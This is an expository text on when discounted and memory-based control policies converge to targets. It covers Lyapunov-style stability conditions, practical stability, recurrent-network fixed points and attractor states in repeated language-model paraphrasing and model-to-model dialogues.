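A change of variables used by Gaitsgory and colleagues limits how fast the state can grow under a discounted optimal policy. Multiplying the state and the action at step t by γ^(t/2) turns the discounted problem into an undiscounted one with dynamics y′ = √γ(2y + v), whose optimal controller drives y to zero. This guarantees only that the original state x grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step in the long run. The same limit holds for any linear system with a quadratic cost on every state variable. At γ = 0.99 the limit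 is about 1.005, so an unstable closed loop would take at least 138 steps to double the state at its long-run rate, which would be easy to miss in a 100-step episode.

### A sufficient condition

Without discounting, the remaining optimal cost falls at each step by exactly what the agent has just paid. With discounting, the later costs also come one step nearer, which raises their weights. To compare the two effects, write g for the cost of a step and u* for the optimal action. Since V(x) = g(x, u*) + γV(x′),

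V(x′) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − g(x, u*)]/γ

The remaining cost therefore falls only if V(x) is below g(x, u*)/(1 − γ), the total discounted cost if the agent's present cost continued forever.

The theorem of Gaitsgory and colleagues builds on this comparison. It assumes that the dynamics and the cost are continuous, that an optimal policy exists, and that the controller can hold the system at the target. Write d for the distance from the target. The other assumptions are:

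- every action in state x costs at least α₁(d)
- the optimal cost V(x) is at most α₂(d)
- V(x) is at most C times the smallest present cost that any action could give in state x, where C < 1/(1 − γ)

Here α₁ and α₂ are continuous functions that are zero at zero and increase without limit. If these conditions hold in every state, the target is asymptotically stable, and every trajectory converges to it.

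For the proof, note that the cost of the optimal action is at least V(x)/C. Subtracting it from V(x) leaves γV(x′) ≤ (1 − 1/C)V(x), so

V(x′) ≤ σV(x), with σ = (C − 1)/(γC)

C is at least 1 because V(x) includes the present cost, so σ is not negative. σ is below 1 exactly when C < 1/(1 − γ). After n steps, V is at most σⁿ times its starting value. If d₀ is the starting distance and dₙ is the distance after n steps, the first two assumptions give α₁(dₙ) ≤ σⁿα₂(d₀). For each n, this bound depends only on the starting distance, and when σ < 1 it shrinks to zero as n grows, as asymptotic stability requires. A function that falls along every trajectory in this way and is zero only at the target is a Lyapunov function.

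The effective horizon must therefore exceed C, which measures the cost of dealing with an error relative to the cost of tolerating it for one step. In the scalar example, doing nothing gives the smallest present cost, x², so C = P. The condition P < 1/(1 − γ) then reduces to γ > 3/4. For γ between 1/3 and 3/4, the optimal policy converges even though the theorem does not apply.

Much of this gap comes from comparing V with the cost of doing nothing, although the controller's actual cost includes the control it applies. Gaitsgory and colleagues show that comparing V with the cost of the optimal action is also enough. In the scalar example, this weaker condition is exact. At γ = 1/3 the controller applies u = −x, which holds the state still and incurs the same cost of 2x² at every step, for a discounted total of 3x².

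We can check the original condition without finding the optimal policy, because the cost of any controller is an upper bound on V. In the scalar example, u = −2x costs 5x² once and nothing afterwards, so C is at most 5 and any γ above 0.8 satisfies the condition. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar bound to a nonlinear system with two state variables, x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = x₂ + u³, and a cost of |x₁|³ + |x₂| + |u|³ per step. The optimal cost is at most 14(|x₁|³ + |x₂|), so the target attracts whenever γ is above 13/14, or equivalently, whenever the effective horizon is longer than 14 steps.

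Some costs don't penalise distance from the target. If the cost is u² alone, for example, u = 0 has zero cost in every state, so the first assumption fails. For such costs, Gaitsgory and colleagues add λ(x) − γλ(x′) to the cost of each step, where λ is a bounded storage function like those in the turnpike results. In the discounted sum, the added terms cancel except for λ at the starting state, so the optimal policy stays the same. If the new cost meets the assumptions, the theorem applies. For x′ = 2x + u with cost u² and x confined to the interval from −1 to 1, they find that for γ above 1/2 the optimal closed loop is x′ = x/(2γ), which converges to zero.

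### When the optimal cost rises on the way to the target

With more than one state variable, even the weaker condition can fail when the optimal policy is stable. Gaitsgory and colleagues study the system x₁′ = 2x₁ + u₁, x₂′ = x₁ + 2x₂ + u₂, where the cost of each step is the sum of the squares of all four variables. The condition based on the smallest present cost holds for γ above about 0.846, and the one based on the optimal action holds above 0.334. The optimal policy is stable for γ above about 0.311.

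When γ is just below 0.334, the optimal cost is no longer a Lyapunov function, because it rises on some steps even though the state converges. At γ = 0.334, one step from the state (0.109, 0.994) raises the optimal cost by 0.0027, but the state still shrinks by about 5% per step in the long run.

Zanon and Gros (2021), in *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC*, add a correction λ(x) to the optimal cost so that the sum falls at every step. They require λ to satisfy two inequalities, one discounted and one not, and in this example they find a suitable λ down to the true threshold. Below the threshold the closed loop is unstable, but they can still satisfy either inequality alone, so neither is enough to guarantee stability.

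For linear systems with quadratic costs, de Brusse and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is stable if and only if some quadratic correction turns V into a Lyapunov function. The correction may be negative in some directions.

These tests require the optimal cost V, so they can't help a designer choose γ before solving the problem. If the model is linear and known, it is also easier to check stability by computing the eigenvalues of the closed loop, the factors by which it multiplies the state in certain directions. De Brusse and colleagues want tests based on V because a learning algorithm may estimate V and use the estimate to check stability.

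### Raising γ can destroy stability

The scalar example has one threshold, above which everything is stable. An example from de Brusse and colleagues behaves differently:

x₁′ = −0.97x₁ + 2u, x₂′ = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u, with cost 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u²

Its optimal closed loop is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12.

With γ = 0 the controller does nothing, and the system settles because both of its eigenvalues have size 0.97. With a slightly larger γ, the controller acts mainly to reduce the next step's cost. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a small positive u lowers x₂ immediately. It also raises x₁, and one step later x₁ adds almost four times its own value to x₂. At γ = 0.05, the solution in this state is u = 0.017, and after two steps x₂ is 1.03 instead of the 0.94 it would have been without control. Over many steps, this policy makes the state grow by about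 2.6% per step. A larger γ gives the later increase in x₂ enough weight to change the policy.

An engineer therefore can't assume that if the optimal policy for one γ is stable, the optimal policy for every larger γ will be too. De Brusse and colleagues describe a common technique of starting with a small γ and increasing it towards 1. In this example, the technique would begin with a stable policy, pass through unstable ones and end with a stable one.

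The general conditions are far from exact here. The test that compares V with the cost of the optimal action holds only for γ of at least 0.97. A new sufficient condition from de Brusse and colleagues lowers this bound to 0.30 by adding a term for how strongly the controls can act on the costly directions. In the scalar example, the new condition gives the exact threshold of 1/3.

When a task fixes γ at a value that makes the optimal policy unstable, the designer can accept a slightly higher discounted cost in exchange for stability. De Brusse and colleagues offer several methods for this. One looks for a stabilising controller as close as possible to the optimal one, and another improves a controller repeatedly while keeping every version stable. In their numerical examples, performance did not drop significantly.

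### Convergence to a neighbourhood

Discounting can also produce a policy that approaches the target but stops short. Suppose that x′ = x + u, so the state stays put without control, and each step costs x² + |u|. Moving the state closer to zero costs 1 per unit of distance, once. It saves about 2|x| per unit at every later step, and the discounted sum of these savings is 2|x|γ/(1 − γ). The move is worthwhile only if this sum exceeds 1. The optimal controller therefore moves the state at once to a distance of

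(1 − γ)/(2γ)

from zero and leaves it there. If the state is already closer than that, the controller does nothing. The distance is 0.5 at γ = 0.5, 0.056 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, any remaining error would cost an infinite amount in total, so the controller would bring the state all the way to zero.

Every state in this interval is a fixed point, so zero is stable but not attractive. The agent incurs a loss of x² at every step, so V(x) = x²/(1 − γ) and the theorem's strict inequality narrowly fails.

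This kind of behaviour is called practical stability. Given a radius δ and a larger radius Δ, any trajectory that starts within Δ of the target must keep its distance from the target below the larger of δ and a bound that shrinks to zero over time. The trajectory therefore ends up within δ of the target, but it may do anything there, including coming to rest away from the target or cycling.

Gaitsgory and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this case. It requires the comparison between V and the present cost to hold only between an inner and an outer distance. In the example with γ = 0.9, it gives a neighbourhood of radius just over 0.185, about three times the true radius.

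*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) establishes practical stability for a broad class of nonlinear systems. The result assumes, roughly, that the controller can bring the system to the target at a reasonable cost and that the costs can be used to detect whether the state is far from the target. The designer can then make δ as small and Δ as large as desired by bringing γ close enough to 1, which is why control theorists call the property semiglobal. Stronger assumptions give stronger forms of stability. As *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost* presents the result, if the undiscounted optimal policy makes the target attract every state, the discounted one does so in the semiglobal, practical sense.

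Gaitsgory and colleagues show the effect in a more realistic model, a simulated chemical reactor. The controller sets the flow and the cooling temperature to produce as much of one substance as possible. At γ = 0.999 the reactor settles at an equilibrium about 0.001 (in their scaled units) from the steady state that is best without discounting. At γ = 0.9 and 0.8 the gap is clearly visible.

### A target that moves with γ

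A trajectory that misses the undiscounted target may be converging exactly to a different one. A standard economic growth model, which has the same form as Grüne's investment example, shows this in a formula. An economy with capital k produces k^α, where 0 < α < 1, and whatever it does not consume becomes the next period's capital k′. The old capital wears out completely (full depreciation). The planner maximises the discounted sum of ln(k^α − k′).

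Suppose that the optimal value has the form A + B ln k. The planner then chooses k′ to maximise

ln(k^α − k′) + γB ln k′

Setting the derivative to zero gives k′ = γB/(1 + γB) × k^α. Putting this back into the value and matching the coefficients of ln k gives B = α/(1 − αγ), which simplifies the rule to

k′ = αγk^α

The planner saves a fraction αγ of output each period, so capital stays constant when k = (αγ)^(1/(1−α)). Taking logarithms of the savings rule shows that the gap between ln k and its steady-state value shrinks to a fraction α of its size each period. Capital therefore converges from any positive starting level for any γ above 0, and the discount factor affects only the level where it settles, not the rate of convergence.

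For α = 1/3, capital settles at about 0.164 if γ = 0.9 and 0.068 if γ = 0.5. As γ approaches 1, the resting level approaches 0.192, which allows the most consumption per period. At γ = 0.9, capital settles 15% below that level, but consumption is only 0.4% lower. An observer who measured only the agent's average performance could easily miss the change in its target. In Grüne's version, the resting level falls from 2.23 without discounting to 1.90 at γ = 0.9.

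Zanon and Gros give a general rule for the resting point. Let ℓ be the cost per step of staying in some state x. Staying forever costs ℓ/(1 − γ), and the optimal cost V(x) can't be higher than this, so

ℓ − (1 − γ)V(x) ≥ 0

The difference is zero exactly when staying is optimal. Under their stability conditions, the optimal policy converges to the state that minimises this difference among all states where the system can rest. So the agent settles in a state that is not worth leaving, even if another resting state has a lower cost per step. In the growth model, the planner could maximise long-run consumption by keeping capital at 0.192, but at γ = 0.9 it is better to consume some of that capital now and slightly less later.

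In a nonlinear example from Zanon and Gros, the state lies between 0 and 1 and the optimal policy converges for every γ. The resting state, found by solving the model's first-order conditions, is 0.50 at γ = 1, 0.51 at γ = 0.99 and 0.55 at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 0.585 as γ approaches 0. Zanon and Gros also cite a local analysis by Grüne and Krügel of problems where the resting state depends on the starting state as well as on γ, so an agent has several possible targets.

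### Discounting and planning length together

A receding-horizon controller that also discounts has two reasons to neglect the future. In the scalar example, the backward recursion becomes

P(k+1) = 1 + 4γP(k)/(1 + γP(k))

and a controller that plans k steps ahead multiplies the state by 2/(1 + γP(k − 1)). Working out when this is below 1 gives the following thresholds:

| Steps planned ahead | Zero attracts if γ is above |
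|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no γ up to 1 is enough |
| 3 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 0.367 |
| 5 | 0.344 |
| no limit | 0.333 |

At γ = 0.4, the state grows by 8% per step if the agent plans three steps ahead and shrinks by 6% per step if it plans four steps ahead. The state never shrinks if γ is below 1/3, however far ahead the agent plans, or if the agent plans only two steps ahead, whatever the value of γ.

*Finite-Horizon Discounted Optimal Control* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2021) proves semiglobal stability for general nonlinear systems with both γ and the planning length as adjustable parameters. It gives bounds on both parameters and conditions under which these bounds are less strict than earlier ones for discounting alone or a finite horizon alone.

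The same analysis applies to value iteration, an algorithm that repeats the backward recursion until the optimal cost has nearly stopped changing. The agent then uses the last rule forever, so the number of iterations acts as the planning length. The usual stopping test is whether two successive cost functions differ by less than a constant θ. In their 2026 paper, Granzotto and colleagues show that this test guarantees only practical stability. Close to the target all the costs are small, so two successive functions can differ by less than θ even if the policy there is poor.

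A tolerance that shrinks with the distance from the target avoids this problem. In the two-variable example with the bound of 14, the tolerance is θ(|x₁|³ + |x₂|). If θ is small enough, the resulting policy brings the state to the target exponentially fast from every start. The convergence condition requires θ to be below 1 − 14(1 − γ), which is 0.3 at γ = 0.95 but only 0.02 at γ = 0.93. The calculation therefore has to be more accurate as γ gets closer to the threshold of 13/14.

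The stronger guarantee can require more computation. With θ = 0.01, the algorithm stopped after 16 iterations under the constant tolerance and 32 under the shrinking one. With θ = 0.1, however, it stopped after 14 iterations under the constant tolerance and 8 under the shrinking one. The theory assumes exact calculation at each iteration, but the experiment used a grid of states and actions, so it illustrates the theorem only approximately.

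### Random disturbances

Steady noise usually keeps the state from settling at a point, so we can expect at most that it keeps returning to some region. A region is recurrent if the state returns to it with probability 1 every time it leaves.

Suppose that noise with mean zero and standard deviation s moves the state in the scalar example at every step. The noise adds a constant to the optimal cost and does not change the best action, so the multiplier m is the same as before. The expected value of x² after one step is m²x² + s². This is smaller than the present x² whenever

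|x| > s/√(1 − m²)

At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 1.10s. When the state is farther than this from zero, its square falls on average, by an amount that grows with distance. A standard result about random processes then implies that the state returns to any slightly larger interval around zero in finite expected time.

If γ is below 1/3 and the noise is normal, the state eventually stops returning near zero and grows without limit. If γ is exactly 1/3, the state follows a random walk. It keeps returning near zero, but the expected return time is infinite. Recurrence alone is therefore weaker evidence of stability than recurrence with a finite expected return time.

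In this example, the condition on the optimal cost must fail near the target. At x = 0 the optimal action costs nothing, but V is positive because noise will cause later costs. A convergence argument can therefore work only outside some neighbourhood of the target, as with practical stability. Zanon and Gros wrote in 2021 that the stochastic case was far from fully understood, and Granzotto and colleagues' 2026 paper still lists an extension to random systems as future work.

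### Approximately optimal networks

A trained network does not follow the optimal policy exactly, but the proof of the sufficient condition leaves some room for error. Suppose that in state x the network's action u satisfies

g(x, u) + γV(x′) ≤ V(x) + e(x)

where V is the true optimal cost. The number e(x) is what the agent would lose by taking this one action and acting optimally afterwards. Repeating the proof with this extra term shows that V still falls whenever

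e(x) < [1/C − (1 − γ)]V(x)

In the scalar example at γ = 0.9, the bracket is about 0.14. If a network's loss in every state is at most p% of V(x), for some fixed p below 14, it still drives the state to zero. If its loss is at most 0.001 everywhere, then by the same calculation the state eventually stays within 0.042 of zero. The allowed percentage falls to zero as γ falls to 3/4, although the optimal policy at γ = 3/4 still halves the state at each step. The true tolerance can therefore be much larger than the proof guarantees.

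More general results allow for some error. The 2021 paper by Granzotto and colleagues covers near-optimal actions, and *Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration*, by Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues, covers systems whose controller comes from an inexact version of value iteration.

These arguments depend on a bound on the loss in every state the agent might visit, whereas training usually measures an average. For example, suppose a network follows the optimal scalar rule at γ = 0.9 except when x is between 0.30 and 0.31, where it holds the state still. If starting states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 1.7% of them lead into this interval, where the state then stays. Holding the state still loses about 38% of V(x) in one step, well above the 14% allowance, but the average discounted cost is only about 1.7% above the optimum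 because so few starting states lead into the interval.

The constant C is also hard to obtain for a network. It depends on the true optimal cost, and an algorithm's estimate of that cost may be least accurate in states that training rarely visited. With a known model, an engineer can bound C using the cost of a simple controller, as in the scalar example. Without a model, the engineer knows that a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, but not whether C is below 100.

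Finally, the theorem applies only when there is a particular target and the cost increases with distance from it, possibly after adding a storage function. Many rewards in reinforcement learning don't have this form. The hopping robot, for example, has no single posture to approach, so the theorem can't be used to show that its gait is stable.

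## Agents whose memory lets them tell the time

The results on discounted policies apply to a controller that chooses its action from the environment's present state alone. Many deployed networks also receive information about the past. A robot's software may keep a record of recent observations, and a language model (a network trained to continue text) usually receives everything written so far in a conversation. Such an agent may be able to work out how long it has been running without a clock. It can then follow a time-indexed policy even though its weights never change.

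### Clues to the time

A robot can count its steps, observe the distance covered or, as Pardo and colleagues note, read a real clock. A network can also receive a stack of its latest observations, or it can be recurrent, carrying an internal state from one step to the next. Language models can also get clues from the position of the latest word in the context window (the text the model can read) and from any budget stated there, such as a message that 20 searches remain.

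| Clue | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clock input | Elapsed or remaining time | Values past the time limit never occurred in training |
| Count kept in memory | Steps since the memory was last cleared | An operator may clear the memory in mid-task |
| Distance covered or fuel left | Progress at the usual speed | The robot may run faster or start further along |
| Stack of recent observations | Recent changes | It soon no longer reaches back to the reset |
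| Position in the context window | Amount of text so far | One long message looks like many short ones |
| Stated budget | Remaining steps | The statement may be wrong or out of date |

An agent that sees a stack of four observations can tell the first three steps from later ones, because the stack is still partly empty. After that, the stack helps it tell the time only if the observations change with time. Pardo and colleagues expect stacks and recurrent memory to help to some extent, but they prefer an explicit time input because it is simpler and makes the learned policy easier to diagnose.

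An agent that has a clue about the time might not use it. Training encourages the agent to use the clue only if acting differently near the end raises the score, and in the scalar control example with T = 5 the gain was only 0.1%. A researcher can test whether the agent uses the clue by holding the environment's state fixed, changing only the clue, and comparing the actions.

### One map for the environment and the memory

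Let h stand for everything in the agent's memory. The agent chooses its action u = π(x, h) from the environment's state and the memory, and then updates the memory by a rule m. One step therefore takes the pair (x, h) to

(f(x, π(x, h)), m(x, h))

If the weights are fixed, this map is the same at every step. Fixed points, attractors and basins are then well defined, but they consist of pairs (x, h), which we can call joint states.

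In the Last Moment problem with T = 5, an agent whose memory counts up from 0 could stay in state A unless the count is 4, when it would jump to B. As with an external clock, this policy is time-indexed in the environment's state but stationary in the joint state. If the count rises forever, there is no fixed point.

An agent's basin can depend on its memory even when that memory does not measure time. Suppose the first thermostat stores its dial setting d. On the day when it is 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 2 + 0.8d degrees. A room that starts at 16 degrees warms to 18 if the stored setting is 20, but cools to 14 if the setting is 15. The temperature alone does not determine the basin, and an operator who clears or edits an agent's memory can move the agent into a different basin without changing its weights or surroundings.

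The example also shows that attraction in the environment doesn't guarantee attraction in the joint state. The temperature returns to 18 if someone nudges it, but if someone nudges the stored setting to 20.1, nothing corrects it and the room settles at 18.08. The joint state has a line of fixed points, one for each setting, and none attracts its neighbours on the line.

### Counting past the end of training

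Suppose a recurrent network learns the five-step policy for the scalar control example by counting steps. At counts 0 to 4 it multiplies the state by 0.385, 0.4, 0.5, 1 and 2. The network never acts at count 5 during training, so what it would do there doesn't affect its training score.

An operator can hold or reset an external clock, but when the counter is in the agent's memory, the trained weights determine what the count does after it reaches 4. If it stays at 4, the state doubles at every step and zero repels it. If it returns to 0, each round of five steps multiplies the state by 0.154, and the joint state approaches a cycle in which x is zero while the count runs through its five values. If it keeps rising, the outcome depends on how the network extrapolates. If the multiplier kept increasing by 1, as it did at the last step, it would be 3, then 4, then 5, and the state would grow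 ever faster.

A fading memory makes the transition more gradual. Suppose h starts at 0 and follows h′ = 0.9h + 0.1, so that h = 1 − 0.9ᵗ after t steps. The network can follow a time-indexed policy during a 20-step episode, by the end of which h reaches 0.88. If the agent keeps running, h approaches 1 and, provided π is continuous, the network's rule approaches π(x, 1). If that limiting rule drives every nearby x to zero at a steady rate, nearby joint states (x, h) converge to (0, 1). But training never tested this rule, because h stayed below 0.88.

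Such a counter is also less precise at later steps. It changes by 0.06 between steps 5 and 6 but by only 0.0005 between steps 50 and 51, so it could time a 20-step sprint much more easily than a 300-step one.

Digital memory of fixed size has finitely many possible contents. If the environment also has finitely many states and nothing is random, the joint state must eventually enter a cycle, by the same argument as for agents without memory. It can take a very long time for a state to repeat. A 20-bit counter returns to zero after about a million steps, and a recurrent network may have thousands of units with 16 or 32 bits each.

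### Fixed points of trained recurrent networks

To find out what a trained memory does, researchers often look for its fixed points. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces the method to work by Sussillo and Barak in 2013. They treat the network as a map F from its internal state h and its input x to the next internal state. With x held constant, a computer searches for states that one update hardly changes by minimising

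q(h) = ½|F(h, x) − h|²

At a fixed point, q is zero. The researcher then calculates the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in h affects the next state, to see whether nearby states approach the fixed point. Researchers have applied this method to networks that store bits, generate sine waves or make decisions that depend on context. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points.

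A small q does not prove that a fixed point exists. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) describes recurrent networks, trained on working-memory tasks, whose internal state slows down in places where there is no fixed point. Some of these places are "ghosts", which draw in nearby trajectories and release them later. A standard example is a state z that moves at speed μ + z², where μ is small and positive. It never stops, but it takes about π/√μ units of time to pass the slow region near zero. With μ = 0.0001 this is 314 units, so a run of 300 units could end before the state escapes. A slow passage could also serve as a timer, because the state's position depends on how long ago it entered.

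Reliable memory does not require fixed-point attractors either. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports recurrent networks that hold discrete memories without them, although networks trained on the same kind of task usually develop lines of fixed points.

For an agent, holding the input constant is a more serious limitation, because the agent's actions change what it observes next. Suppose that x′ = x + u, that the agent's memory follows h′ = 0.5h + 0.5x, and that it acts on the memory with u = −1.5h. If we hold x constant, h converges to x, so the memory has an attracting fixed point for every input. If we let the actions change x, the joint state spirals outwards, growing by about 12% per step in the long run. If the agent acted directly on x, with u = −1.5x, the state would converge to zero, since x′ = −0.5x. The delay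 in the memory therefore causes the instability, which an analysis of the memory alone would miss.

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over 50 internal steps while the image stays constant. The network has 4,096 neurons and a separate memory of how pairs of them have been active together. Hannagan froze this memory and the record of recent activity, then repeated the rest of the update. The network reached a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, taken from 256 images at various steps. He also restarted the frozen map 3,456 times from random states and from other images' states, and every run converged to the same fixed point as before. These restarts are strong evidence of attraction because they test many starting states instead of one trajectory.

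However, the real network's memory always runs, so the fixed point moves at every step and the neurons' state follows one step behind. The state's average distance was 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. Hannagan measured attraction towards a moving target over the 50 steps used in both training and deployment. This doesn't show whether the state would settle after step 50, and its movements grew larger within the 50 steps.

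The memory also contains a kind of counter, because its update rule depends on the number of steps taken. The memory is almost a plain average over all steps so far, so step 10 changes it with a weight of 1/10 and step 50 with a weight of 1/50. The joint state therefore has to include the number of steps taken.

Untrained networks of this type have attractors, like the random policies on a grid. But settling down would harm the trained network, because its answer depends on the variety of states it passes through. When Hannagan held the neurons' state constant from step 10 or 20 onwards but let the memory keep accumulating, final accuracy fell from 73% to between 2% and 3%.

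### Strengthening attraction in a robot's controller

If attraction made behaviour more reliable, strengthening it should improve a controller. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ghost Attractor Networks* with a small network that turns the output of a large vision-and-language model into robot movements. At each control step, the network sets an internal state from the robot's own sensor readings. It then moves this state a few short steps, mostly downhill, on a learned surface whose valleys are meant to correspond to different behaviours. The final state determines the next movements. The controller succeeded in 81.5% of attempts on a simulated benchmark of ten tabletop tasks, with 20 attempts at each task.

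Four changes intended to strengthen the attraction all lowered this figure:

| Change to the network | Contraction per internal step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 81.5% |
| Push different tasks' end states apart | about 40% | 74.5% |
| Pull trajectories towards the attractor | 85% | 65.5% |
| Confine attraction to part of the internal state | 97% | 77.5% |
| Use a fixed bowl-shaped surface | 33% | 72.5% |

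Only two of the changes made the internal state contract faster. The one with the fastest contraction reduced success least, by 4 percentage points, or 8 attempts out of 200, which could easily be chance. The loss of 16 points is too large to explain by chance. The experiment shows that stronger internal attraction can accompany worse performance, but not that success falls steadily as attraction increases. Error on recorded demonstrations did not predict the drop in success, because it stayed the same or fell under all four changes.

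This attraction takes place within a single control step, while the camera image and the instruction stay constant, so it is not an attractor of the robot and its surroundings. Another version of the network has a memory because it carries its internal state over to the next control step. This version succeeded 82.5% of the time on average over five training runs. Wang and colleagues leave open whether its memory converges from one control step to the next, and report that adding explicit attraction to its training lowered its success rate.

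### Contexts that keep growing

A language-model agent usually adds to its memory instead of overwriting it as a recurrent network does. After each step, software appends the model's latest output and any reply from the environment to the context, so the context keeps growing and can never equal an earlier one. Even an agent that writes "wait" forever has no fixed point or cycle in its full state. A context with 51 copies of the word differs from one with 50, and the model can respond to that difference.

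In practice a model can read only a limited amount of text, so the software eventually has to stop the agent or discard some text. If it discards text, the rule for doing so becomes part of the closed loop. We can look for attractors in three ways, each with its own assumptions.

If an agent keeps only the latest W tokens, it has finitely many possible contexts. In a finite environment with no randomness, it must therefore end in a cycle. With random choices, it ends in a recurrent class. This assumes that the state includes any other store the agent has, such as a file of notes. It gives no useful limit on the time to reach the cycle or class, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts. Truncation doesn't necessarily remove the clock, since a model that ends each message with a step number can keep incrementing it long after the early messages have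 gone.

Another option is for the model to replace its context with a summary from time to time. We can then study the map from one summary and environment state to the next. This assumes that the software deletes the text each summary replaces, and that the summary has a limited length. If each summary includes the number of steps so far, no summary will repeat until that number no longer fits.

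Finally, we can leave the context alone and ask whether some observable settles, such as the topic of conversation or the chosen action. This requires the fewest changes to the agent but the strongest assumption. An observable has attractors of its own only if its next value depends on its present value alone, apart from chance. Otherwise, it may stay constant while the rest of the state moves towards a change. In the Last Moment problem with T = 300, for example, an agent that counts the entries in its context chooses "stay" 299 times and then jumps, so its action seems to have converged long before the jump.

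### Language models that read their own output

Repeated paraphrasing avoids the growing context because each round starts from only the latest text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two similar forms. They measured this as 1 minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, where edit distance is the share of the text that must change to turn one into the other. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A single paraphrase typically has an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, or a score of 0.32.

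Alternation alone does not show attraction, since the cycles of x′ = −x attract nothing. Two other findings are better evidence. Each successive paraphrase was more predictable to the models, and the alternatives they generated in a round became nearly identical, so the texts were converging. The alternation also survived disturbances. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

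These results suggest attraction but don't establish it. A disturbed text could have moved to a neighbouring cycle instead of returning to the original one, and the score would not distinguish these outcomes. Fifteen rounds also can't show that the alternation lasts.

The length of the cycle depended on memory. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous text and asked for a text different from both, the cycle lengthened from two rounds to three. The state in that experiment is a pair of texts, so the cycle is a property of the model and its memory together.

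Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, also studied repeated paraphrasing but found convergence to a single region. The two results are compatible because Tacheny measured meaning instead of wording, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Two wordings of the same sentence can alternate forever while their embeddings hardly change. When Tacheny repeatedly asked the model to negate its latest text, no stable region appeared.

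Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of a cluster, meaning a stretch of the run in which successive embeddings stay similar and close to their common centre, apart from brief exceptions. This definition can be applied to a single finite run, but it doesn't require other starting texts to approach the same region, so meeting it doesn't show that the region attracts trajectories, only that one stayed there. Tacheny says that he doesn't claim convergence as the number of steps goes to infinity, and that the embedding need not be the true state.

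Conversations between models do have growing contexts. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of one model and others between different models. They embedded each response and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. Conversations between copies began in a shared region of the embedding space and then separated by model. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions, as did conversations in which neither copy had to take a side.

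One of their main statistics is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. For each model, they divide the average squared distance to the nearest other model's end points by the average squared spread of the model's own end points. The values ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. This ratio can never be below 1, and it would be about 2 for two sets of end points drawn from the same distribution, yet they interpret any value above 1 as separation. The evidence for distinct regions therefore has to come from their plots, repeated runs and other measures.

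The debates between different models show that the end region depends on the partner. On average, a pair's end points were 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, and GPT-4.1 nano about 67%. The partner is part of each model's environment, so changing the partner changes the closed loop, and we should expect it to end elsewhere. These debates don't test whether a model would return to its usual region after a disturbance, because the partner was present throughout.

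Ko and Geiping also recount the best-known case, which Anthropic described in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of its Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up largely of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort dialogues into six phases. Dialogues from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the last two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there.

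The same kind of ending occurs often in Anthropic's conversations, which is evidence that many different openings lead to it. A single long run could not provide that evidence. But dialogues that stay in the last phases until they stop only show persistence within a finite run. The context also keeps growing after the messages have shrunk to a few symbols, so at most the style of the messages has converged.

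## What episodes of limited length show about long-run targets

The dialogues between language models stopped while they were still in the last phases, so nobody knows what would have come next. A similar doubt applies to any agent that researchers train and test in short episodes, even if it has no memory and follows one fixed rule. In a given environment, the rule determines the agent's attractors, but T steps of behaviour may not be enough to identify them.

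### Why the score leaves the attractor open

The argument has three premises:

1. The return over T steps depends only on the states that the agent visits in those steps and on what it does there.
2. A stationary policy also assigns actions to states that no T-step episode reaches.
3. An agent that keeps running may enter those states, and where it ends up then depends on its actions there.

Two stationary policies can act alike in every state they visit within T steps, earn the same return and still have different attractors. For example, a robot starts every 50-step episode in cell 0 of a long corridor and earns 1 for each cell it advances. Two policies both step forward in cells 0 to 49, so both earn 50. In cell 50, one policy stays there forever, while the other continues to cell 60 and then paces between cells 59 and 60 forever. Each episode ends on arrival at cell 50, so neither policy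 ever acts there, and running more episodes from cell 0 would not reveal the difference.

The third premise fails if nothing is random and the complete state repeats within T steps, because the agent is then in a cycle. But a robot's joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly. At best they nearly repeat, so they could still drift slowly.

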